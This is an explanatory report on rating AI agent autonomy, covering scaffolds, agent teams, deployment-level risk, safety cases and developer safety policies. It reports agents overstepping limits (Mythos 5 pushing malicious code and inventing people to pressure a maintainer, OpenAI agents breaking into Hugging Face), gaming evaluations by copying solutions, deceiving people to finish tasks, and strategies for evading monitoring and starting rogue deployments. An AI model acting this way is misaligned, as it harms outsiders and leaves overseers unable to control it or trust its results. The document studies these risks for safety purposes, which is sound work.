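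The way a scaffold handles tool calls sometimes matters more than the tools themselves. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 percentage points on τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. That difference was only 4 tasks out of 15, though, and chance alone could easily have shifted the score by 2 tasks.

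The two kinds of score matter for different risks. The score for finished work is more relevant to whether the coding agent might replicate. If the agent mistypes a command to a cloud provider, it gets an error message and tries again, so even a fairly high rate of bad calls offers little protection. Individual calls deserve more attention when the concern is accidents, because one valid but mistaken command could delete a database or send money to a stranger. Assessing that risk requires measuring how often the agent makes harmful calls that the system accepts, which neither a format check nor a success rate records.

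### Teams of agents

A scaffold can also run many copies of a model at once. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under a researcher's direction, using Prove2Me, a platform for dividing up mathematical proofs. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run without the platform or the researcher.

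This time 1,000 agents had general tools: a command line, a file editor, a shared store of code and a shared database where they claimed tasks and left notes. One agent led and 999 helped. The team finished in 28.7 hours, used about 2 billion output tokens instead of 6 billion, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

Anthropic gave the larger team of agents 60 statements to prove as milestones, along with a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved. The larger team also ran on a newer model, so comparing the two runs can't show how much the team's size contributed. The second run does show that a large team can organise a long project with an ordinary database, without a specialised platform or a person directing the work.

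The task suited a team unusually well because it splits into pieces that agents can work on at the same time. A computer checks every piece, so one agent's mistake can't spoil the others' work unnoticed. METR's definition of a long task excludes tasks that divide into independent pieces. A team might therefore complete a project far longer than the time horizon of any of its members, and evaluators couldn't predict this from those time horizons.

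Teams have shown less advantage on other tasks. Nadgir and colleagues let GPT-5.4 use up to 1, 3, 6 or 9 helper agents at a time on the corrected CORE-Bench. It scored 95%, 97%, 92% and 97%, compared with 95% with no helpers. These differences amount to one or two tasks, and the score without helpers was already too high for them to improve it much. In Starace's study, a scaffold that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater beat the simple loop on harder questions for Anthropic's models but not for Google's or OpenAI's.

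A team of agents uses more computing than one agent, so a fair comparison gives both the same total. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) frames the choice as making a single agent stronger or running more agents in parallel. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of written skills can nearly match a team's performance with far fewer tokens, until the library contains too many easily confused skills. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) calls the question of when a team beats one strong model with tools "empirically open".

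How agents relate to each other probably matters more than how many there are. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when one treats another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but have trouble working together as long-lived equals with their own goals. Even a clear handoff can go wrong, as it did between the two Qwen agents in the Palisade study. Evaluators therefore can't infer a team's rating from its members' ratings and have to test the team itself.

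The agents in a team can run on different models and have different owners. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can cause harm by combining models that are harmless separately, so testing each model alone is not enough.

### A model's score as a lower bound

A test measures a model's success rate with one scaffold and one budget. The model's best rate is the highest it could reach with any scaffold and budget available to its users. So if its true success rate with one of those scaffolds is 42%, its best rate is at least 42% and may be far higher. According to Starace, METR treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds for this reason. In its original study, METR had used two to three weeks of an engineer's time to tune scaffolds for two of the models and less for the rest.

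A model that succeeds at a task in any scaffold can do that task, but a failure shows only that it could not do the task with that particular scaffold. Because inability arguments depend on failures, a poor scaffold undermines them more than other safety arguments.

A measured score can still be too high to serve as a lower bound on an agent's ability if the agent copied its answers. Before Dan and colleagues cut off internet access, one leading model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it "solved". It solved only 237 of those tasks once it could no longer reach the solutions.

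To find a model's maximum ability, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running it in several scaffolds and taking the highest score. This would have prevented the original error with Opus 4.5, since trying one more scaffold was enough to expose it. METR's near-tie suggests that evaluators don't always need the most elaborate scaffold on the market.

Taking the highest score introduces a small bias, however. Suppose five scaffolds all have a true success rate of 50%, and evaluators test each on 50 tasks. By chance alone, the best of the five will score about 58% on average. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring it on another.

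Choosing the best scaffold separately for each task exaggerates the model's ability much more. Nadgir and colleagues calculate that Opus 4.5 would score 100% this way, and take this as a sign that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve. But Opus 4.5 failed 18%, 18% and 10% of tasks in its three scaffolds. If those failures were independent, it would fail in all three on about 0.3% of tasks, or 0.1 of a task out of 39. Three attempts at each task in a single scaffold might have scored nearly as high.

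A more serious objection is that today's best scaffold may not be the best one next month. If a policy had required stronger safeguards for any model scoring above 50% on CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 would have passed as safe at 42%, and that finding would have been out of date within about a week. Nobody knows how much scaffolds will improve. Gundlach and colleagues say they have too little data over time to measure past improvement or how much room remains, and that progress may level off once developers settle on the best current designs.

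Developers could allow for future scaffolds with a safety margin, but a margin based on the worst known case would be useless. If the limit were 50%, subtracting the 36 points that Opus 4.5 gained would lower it to 14%, which all four models in the table above exceed in both scaffolds. Records of failed attempts would give a better margin. Kapoor and colleagues found an obstacle in the scaffold or test environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. If an agent fails 60 tasks out of 100 and 24 of the failures involve such an obstacle, evaluators could report a score of 40% and warn that repairs alone might raise it to 64%. This margin would still miss gains from new methods of planning or teamwork.

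The objection is strongest for models with downloadable weights. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can retest it and restrict access if the result is worse.

### When to test again

Evaluators sometimes apply findings about an earlier model to a new one. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, partly because it saw "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". Evaluators can use the same reasoning when the model stays the same but the software around it changes. The evidence on scaffolds supports retesting when any of the following happens.

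- The agent gains a tool that allows a new kind of action, such as making payments. A more convenient file editor matters less if the agent already has a command line.
- The developer replaces the scaffold, or trains the model further to work in a particular one.
- The budget rises well beyond the tested amount, or a new scaffold can make use of a budget that the old one wasted.
- One agent becomes a team, or an existing team gains a shared memory or the ability to start more agents.
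- Someone outside the company gets a much higher score from the same model, as Carlini did.

Developers update scaffolds too often to repeat every dangerous-capability test after each update. They could instead run a fixed set of ordinary tasks each time and repeat the full tests if the score rises noticeably. The set has to be large, because Vats and Golev could not reliably distinguish most of their scaffolds with 50 tasks, while Dan and colleagues could detect a difference of 1.7 points with 642. The tasks also have to be hard enough that the score can still rise.

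## Rating the deployment as well as the agent

An agent can become more dangerous without any change to its model or scaffold. Suppose a manager raises the spending limit on the coding agent's cloud account and moves the reviewer to another project. The agent would score the same on every capability test, so only an assessment of the deployed system, including its permissions and overseers, could detect the difference.

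### One agent in two deployments

Suppose the coding agent produces a running copy of itself in 20% of its attempts at the replication run. Its developer uses it in-house, with the spending limit, the log and the reviewer. A small software firm licenses the same agent and runs it on its own servers, with unrestricted internet access and a company credit card, and nobody checks its work. In each place the agent does 10,000 tasks a year and tries to copy itself in one task out of 10,000.

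Multiplying the invented figures in this table gives a rough estimate of how many attempts succeed.

| | In-house | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that the agent has the access it needs | 5% | 100% |
| Success rate, given access | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that nobody stops it | 10% | 100% |
| Expected successful copies a year | 0.001 | 0.2 |

The agent has the same capability score in both places, but the developer can expect one escaped copy in a thousand years and the small firm one in five years. A much weaker agent that succeeded only 1% of the time would produce 0.01 escaped copies a year at the small firm. That is ten times as many as the stronger agent produces at the developer, so ranking these two cases by capability would put them in the wrong order.

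Capability still matters in this calculation because a success rate of zero would make the result zero in any deployment, which is why inability arguments are attractive. The rows also affect each other, since a stronger model might find a way around the spending limit or write changes that deceive the reviewer. The developer would therefore have to re-estimate the 5% and the 10% for each new model.

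### Whether safety is a property of a model

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying where and how people will use it. The essay, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil (now AI as Normal Technology), mainly concerns misuse by people.

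1. Whether a model's output does harm usually depends on what somebody does with it.
2. The model usually lacks that information, and a person with bad intentions can withhold it.
3. So the model cannot reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It will either help some criminals or refuse many honest users.
4. So the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

Phishing is their clearest example. An email that tells someone to click a link because of an urgent deadline is ordinary, and the harm comes from the web page behind the link. A model that writes only the email isn't given the page, so to be sure of not helping with phishing, it would have to refuse to write any emails. But an email scanner can check the link against a list of known malicious addresses.

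Narayanan and Kapoor exempt some material, such as sexual images of children, from the first step because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also think the argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse.

The second step is less convincing for agents than it was for the chatbots of 2024. An agent that runs a whole phishing operation builds the fake page, sends the emails and collects the passwords, so it has most of the context that the email-writing model lacked. A careful criminal could still divide the work among several agents so that none sees all of it, but this takes effort and gives up some of the benefit of having an agent.

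*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) raised an early objection to the last step. It argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that choosing between them takes careful judgement in each case. This seems right, and it is compatible with most of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They say that training models to refuse is insufficient, not that it is useless.

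Capability tests still have many uses under Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion, because whether a model can find a flaw in a program does not depend on who is asking. They want testers to build the most powerful attack tools possible from the latest models, to give defenders early warning. They also want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that proved its model could run an attack it had no way to prevent would have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

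The essay has little on agents that do harm without being asked to. In that case the agent's propensity to do harm matters too, and this depends at least partly on the model. An incident in AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026 provides unusually direct evidence of how much the model and its surroundings each contribute.

### The July 2026 incident

To compare two simulated networks, AISI ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. It gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber work. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

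The agent could not have reached the maintainer without internet access. The software developer Simon Willison called the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that access and the missing filters. AISI identified other contributing conditions. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the runs had no live monitoring. A general security alarm detected unusual traffic on 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began, and AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour.

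All seven models had internet access and no filters, but they did not behave alike.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

If the runs were independent, a gap as large as the one between the first two models would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Even so, the surroundings alone probably do not explain the differences in the table.

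Later experiments also suggest that the model contributed to the incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this incident and three of Anthropic's own to a failure of operational security and to its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

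An evaluator who recorded only whether the agents solved the challenge would have missed all of this, and one who rated only the surroundings would have treated seven different models alike. For its own tests, AISI (2026) requires the environment to prevent harm however the model behaves, so the rule does not depend on predicting what the model will do.

### Agents outside their test environments

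The agents in AISI's test had permission to use the internet, so they did not escape. In several other cases in 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems during tests that were supposed to be closed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

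Anyone who had rated those tests from their written description would have put the agents' internet access at zero. Anthropic learned that this was wrong only when it searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in records that the search had missed. A later scan of about 481 million records found no further cases as serious. Assessors of a deployment need to test what an agent can reach, because a list of intended permissions may be wrong.

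These incidents changed some of Narayanan and Kapoor's views. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the break-in. They concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model. They still favour putting extra effort into control rather than alignment (making models reliably act as intended). The AISI figures are a reason not to neglect alignment, since five models in the same test took no unsanctioned action.

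### Means, motive and opportunity at four companies

METR applied this wider kind of assessment to whole companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, covering February and March 2026, assesses whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how staff used the models. One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, acting as a hostile model and testing the company's monitoring.

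80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) sorts the inquiry into the three questions a detective might ask.

**Means.** The agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent. The researcher at Anthropic collected 32 strategies for defeating the monitoring, 16 that would work and 16 that would not, and the company's best models did little better than chance at telling them apart.

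**Motive.** Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Extra computing power could help with that, so an agent might have reason to take some. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain lasting power.

**Opportunity** depends on the permissions an agent inherits from the employee who runs it, and on who or what is monitoring it. Tests of a model cannmeasure it, because it depends on the company's security. METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, although its quality varied.

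METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. The researcher at Anthropic estimated that a model acting this way would be caught within days, or weeks at most. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

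The reassuring half of that conclusion is a claim about the people investigating the agents as well as about what the agents can't do. The same agents might have stayed hidden for a long time in a company that never looked for them. No component test of "stealth" could give a result that held for both companies.

The conclusion is also becoming outdated, because GPT-6 Astra's success on AISI's hardened network gives developers much less reason to assume that agents cannot break into internal systems. But that network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that an agent could survive an investigation.

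METR argues that, for risks from misaligned agents, periodically repeating such an assessment of each company is more promising than assessing each model at release. Its reasoning is sound, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and agents inside the company have the most direct access to the weights and computing power.

### When a deployment rating stops applying

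A rating of the in-house coding agent does not cover a copy running somewhere else. Someone who downloads or steals the weights gets the model without the log, the spending limit or the reviewer, and can train it further until it stops refusing requests. If the weights are published, the developer cannot know in advance how the model will be deployed, so it must rely on capability tests and on defences that other people maintain. If the weights are secret, protection against theft is part of the deployment and needs rating too. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI each require two people to approve access to the weights.

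Narayanan and Kapoor drew a different lesson from their argument in 2024. They reasoned that if the important defences are outside the model, publishing the weights might make little difference. An email scanner, for example, works equally well against open and closed models. But they acknowledged that closed models have one advantage, because the developer can review hundreds of requests from one account and spot a pattern that no single request would reveal.

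They proposed judging each release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other tools. At the time, they and other researchers estimated that the marginal risk of open models was low for automated searches for software flaws and substantial for sexual images made without consent. By September 2026 they were calling AI-assisted hacking an urgent risk. Estimates of marginal risk therefore need revisiting as models improve, just as capability scores do.

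Reviews also take time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November and covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A manager can change an agent's permissions in a minute, so a deployment rating has to state the conditions it assumes, such as the spending limit and the share of the agent's changes that a person reads, for staff to know when the rating no longer applies.

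Outsiders depend on the company for most of the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto their review, though it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. METR had far more access for a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

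Auditors' access is improving. The Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team has, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Readers will still have to take much of such an analysis on trust. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors have little to audit so far, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute.

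### Safety cases based on inability, access, oversight and alignment

A developer can use several kinds of safety case to argue that the coding agent will not cause a disaster, and each kind fails in different circumstances.

| Basis of the case | Central claim | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The agent could not do it if it tried | A stronger model, a better scaffold, a human helper |
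| Restricted access | The agent cannot reach what it would need | A new permission, a configuration mistake, copied weights |
| Oversight | Somebody would notice and stop it in time | A tired reviewer, an agent that can fool the monitor, harm that happens too fast |
| Alignment | The agent would not try | Behaviour in use that differs from behaviour in tests |

Capability tests apply most directly to the first row. The second requires an inspection of the deployment, and the third requires exercises like the one METR's researcher carried out at Anthropic. Developers will need the second and third as models improve, because neither assumes a weak agent. But both still depend on the agent being unable to do something more specific, such as break out of a closed network or deceive a reviewer.

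Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines these approaches. Its first claim about misalignment is an inability claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The next three concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and how much harm would follow. Two more concern mitigation, including monitoring, protection of the weights and human review of code. The company rates its measures as likely to prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it knows about, or from kinds that appear only in particular contexts. It rates them only "somewhat likely" to succeed against a hidden misalignment that affected everything a model did.

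Several layers are safer than one, but how much safer depends on whether they tend to fail together. Suppose inability, alignment and oversight each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.1% of cases. But a model with strong covert capabilities could be better at passing alignment tests dishonestly and at evading monitors. If the failure of the first layer raised the chance of failure in each of the others to 50%, all three would fail in 2.5% of cases, 25 times as often.

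Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. If so, the case for low risk depended mostly on the layer that weakens as models become more capable. They judged the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Earlier that year, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models.

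A developer who stops relying on an agent's inability to do harm and relies on oversight instead has to measure the overseers as carefully as evaluators have measured agents. The coding agent's developer could plant harmful changes among the agent's ordinary work and count how many the reviewer approves. 80,000 Hours describes the same check for AI monitors, using invented examples of misconduct. If the developer plants 30 changes and the reviewer catches them all, the true miss rate could still be close to 10%, since a reviewer who misses one in ten has about a 4% chance of a perfect score. The planted changes also have to be as subtle as those the agent could write, so the developer still needs to know how capable the agent is.

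## How developers' safety policies have divided and recombined autonomy

A rating of autonomy changes what a developer does only if its policy attaches a consequence to the rating. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published their first such policies in 2023 and 2024 and have since rewritten them. At first, each company treated an agent's ability to replicate as a sign that a model needed stronger safeguards. By July 2026, none of the three policies had a binding threshold that a model would cross simply by being able to replicate. The companies had instead written autonomy into their thresholds for hacking, evading oversight and speeding up AI research.

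### OpenAI's single category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, "model autonomy", and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or below in every category with safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if it rated high or below in every category.

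| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when told to |
| Medium | Complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, such as a rented server, or do well-specified coding tasks in a small or artificial project |
| High | Do open-ended, novel machine-learning work in real production code that would be a significant step towards improving itself |
| Critical | Survive profitably and replicate with little instruction, or copy its own weights past the security then in place, or do AI research with no human help |

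OpenAI grouped these abilities because it considered autonomy a prerequisite for self-exfiltration, self-improvement and acquiring resources. But each level measures something different. The medium level concerns general competence, the high level concerns only AI research, and a model can reach the critical level in three unrelated ways. If the coding agent were good at earning money and running copies of itself but poor at research, it would go straight from medium to critical, and tests for the high level would give no warning. The critical criterion about weights also depends on OpenAI's security as well as on the model, so a lapse in security could suddenly raise a model's rating.

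### The five criteria behind the split

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divided model autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement became a "tracked category". OpenAI measures it before each major release and sets thresholds and safeguards for it. Long-range autonomy became a "research category", as did autonomous replication and adaptation. OpenAI promises to study the threat from these two and develop tests for them, but it sets no level at which it would withhold a model.

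To become a tracked category, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria.

1. The risk is plausible, meaning that someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. It is measurable, with tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. It is severe. OpenAI sets the bar at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
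4. It is new, in that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

OpenAI argued that self-improvement deserved its own category because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities would be a distinct risk, and because it requires different tests from long-range autonomy and replication. OpenAI did not track those two because it considered their threat models too immature, but it thought both might qualify later. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the change as a way to focus on the most important risks.

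OpenAI did not specify which criteria replication failed. Measurability was probably not the main obstacle, since AISI published its RepliBench tests in the same year. OpenAI could object that RepliBench measures whether an agent can replicate, while the criterion asks for tests that track severe harm. The harder problem is showing how replication would lead to that harm. A copy of the coding agent does no harm just by running on a rented server. To kill thousands of people, it would have to do something else, such as attack a power grid.

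OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication covers an agent that survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and commits crimes that add up to severe harm, all without using any capability from a tracked category. That excludes hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI research. Enormous financial fraud might still qualify, but most scenarios in which rogue copies do severe harm involve at least one of the excluded capabilities. The definition keeps the categories from overlapping but leaves few threats that count as replication, which partly explains why the threat model for replication looked immature.

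The measurability criterion also means that a serious danger nobody can yet measure gets weaker treatment than a well-understood one, because a capability must meet all five criteria to be tracked. OpenAI's best defence is that an untestable threshold would not constrain anyone, since staff could always argue that a model was below it. Research categories are a reasonable compromise if the company sets a date for deciding whether to track them, but the framework promises only periodic reviews.

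### Hacking combined with long-range autonomy

OpenAI only partly separated autonomy from the tracked categories. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to realise one of the framework's "High" threats, such as a cyberattack. This is a whole-task definition, and it makes autonomy depend on the dangerous act in question.

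In OpenAI's cybersecurity category, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating entire operations against reasonably hardened targets. According to a clause in that category, if such a model also had long-range autonomy and could get past OpenAI's isolation and monitoring of its models, the company might lose the ability to track and reduce every other risk.

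1. OpenAI relies on computer systems to confine its models, log what they do and test them.
2. A model that is good enough at hacking could evade or alter those systems.
3. A model with long-range autonomy could do so over many steps without anyone directing it.
4. OpenAI could then no longer trust its evidence about that model in any category.

If OpenAI rates a model High for hacking, it needs safeguards against criminal users before releasing the model, and safeguards against the model itself before using it widely in-house. OpenAI needs the in-house safeguards whether or not anyone has demonstrated long-range autonomy. For a model with long-range autonomy, a High rating in any tracked category also calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment. In that report, OpenAI can argue that the model cannot act autonomously, that its values or its obedience to instructions would prevent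 harm, that overseers would stop it, or that it lacks the necessary access.

The first of these arguments does not apply to models rated "Critical" for cyber capability, because OpenAI's definition of that rating includes autonomy. A model qualifies if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Autonomy therefore remains part of OpenAI's cyber category, although OpenAI no longer tracks it separately.

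The combination in the clause occurred in 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them in the Hugging Face incident and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical cyber threshold as signs of growing risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was rewriting its framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%.

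On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework, which OpenAI had said it expected to update before any model reached that level. Apparently, it had not done so in time. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards along with the rating.

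### From rented hardware to stealth at Google

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, set a threshold called "Autonomy level 1" for models that could acquire resources on their own and use them to run and maintain additional copies of themselves on rented hardware. For the coding agent, this would mean completing the replication run and also paying for the hardware.

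Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, has no such level, but instead has one for stealth and situational awareness. Situational awareness here means the ability to discover and use relevant details of the model's setting, and stealth means the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

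The new level covers some dangers that the old one missed. For example, an agent could undermine control without leaving its developer's servers by hiding a flaw in the monitoring software it helps to write. But the new level doesn't cover an agent that copies itself openly. Google's staff would notice such an agent inside Google and shut it down, but they might not notice one that a criminal has deliberately released, because the criminal can run it where they aren't watching.

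This is a "tracked" level, which Google introduced for significant risks below its "critical" levels. Once a model reaches it, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk. Google must judge that risk acceptable before releasing the model or using it in-house in high-risk ways. It can do so because the safeguards are good enough or because the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. A high capability rating therefore leads to a judgement about the whole deployment, including the model's propensities, and does not by itself prevent release. Critical levels also require a safety case.

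Google has two critical levels for AI research. A model reaches the "acceleration" level if it has been used to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the "automation" level if it can fully do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google recommends protecting a model's weights more strongly at the automation level than at the acceleration level.

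Google thinks the most expensive security is not worth its cost at the level where AI accelerates research, partly because it expects the acceleration to come from systems of models built into its workflows rather than from a model alone. A thief who took only the weights would have just part of what made research faster. This is a rare case in which a policy draws a practical conclusion from the difference between a model and a whole system. The reasoning depends on the workflows being hard to rebuild, and a rival laboratory that stole the weights might already have good ones.

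The acceleration level also depends on what has already happened at Google, not on a test of what a model could do. This is reasonable because Google doesn't expect anyone to try much harder at AI research than it does itself. Evaluators of other dangers, by contrast, have to worry that outsiders will get better performance from a model than they did. Google also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels so that it doesn't find out too late that one has been reached.

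The tracked levels were still in use later in the year. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) described them in September, and in October Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed a new model against both tracked and critical levels.

### Anthropic's trigger and checkpoint

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made autonomous replication and adaptation a trigger for stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

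In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the replication trigger with a checkpoint. According to the changelog in version 2.2 (2025), Anthropic had chosen replication because it wanted some threshold while it developed a better sense of the threats. It now believed that replication at the levels it had first considered did not require ASL-3.

A model reached the new checkpoint if it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. By then, Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so. It would also publish an update on its progress and begin testing for two more serious thresholds. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could completely take over the job of a junior researcher who works remotely, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic considered both thresholds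 ruled out for any model below the checkpoint. It was therefore using the checkpoint to make an inability argument based on general skill, much like METR's use of time horizons, and this argument worked only as long as models stayed below the checkpoint.

Anthropic also found it awkward to write exact tests into its policy. While the 2023 policy was in force, the company's staff replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks with ones they considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Version 2.0 stopped specifying tests in advance. It required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, and to act as though the model had crossed the threshold if it could not.

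By February 2026, it was becoming hard to show that a model had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but warned that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company had therefore promised sabotage risk reports for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

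### A threshold for how people use a system

Two weeks later, version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaced the research thresholds and introduced one for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities". Version 3.4, from July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), calls the same threshold "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It applies to AI systems that meet all of these conditions:

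- people rely on them heavily
- they have extensive access to sensitive assets
- they have a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals autonomously
- as a result, they could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raised the odds of a later global catastrophe.

Two of these conditions concern the deployment, so the policy lists its thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first to systems inside large AI companies, where they could influence how developers train the next models and what evidence developers see about safety.

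The in-house coding agent could therefore cross the threshold because a manager gave it more access, with no change to its model. The same agent at the small software firm from the previous section would probably not cross it, even though in that invented example the firm could expect 200 times as many escaped copies. Anthropic can defend this difference because only the agent inside an AI company could corrupt future models. But the threshold is about sabotage, so it would be a poor measure of replication risk.

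The main consequence is that Anthropic promises to describe its systems' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk in regular Risk Reports. It also recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. The argument can rely on limited capability at first, but should later draw on restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence about propensity. Anthropic's August report calls this danger "Autonomy threat model 1", so the company still uses "autonomy" to name a kind of threat, though it no longer has a separate autonomy threshold.

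### Twice the pace of research

Anthropic's other threshold related to autonomy concerns automated research. Its definition has changed repeatedly because the rate of AI progress is hard to measure.

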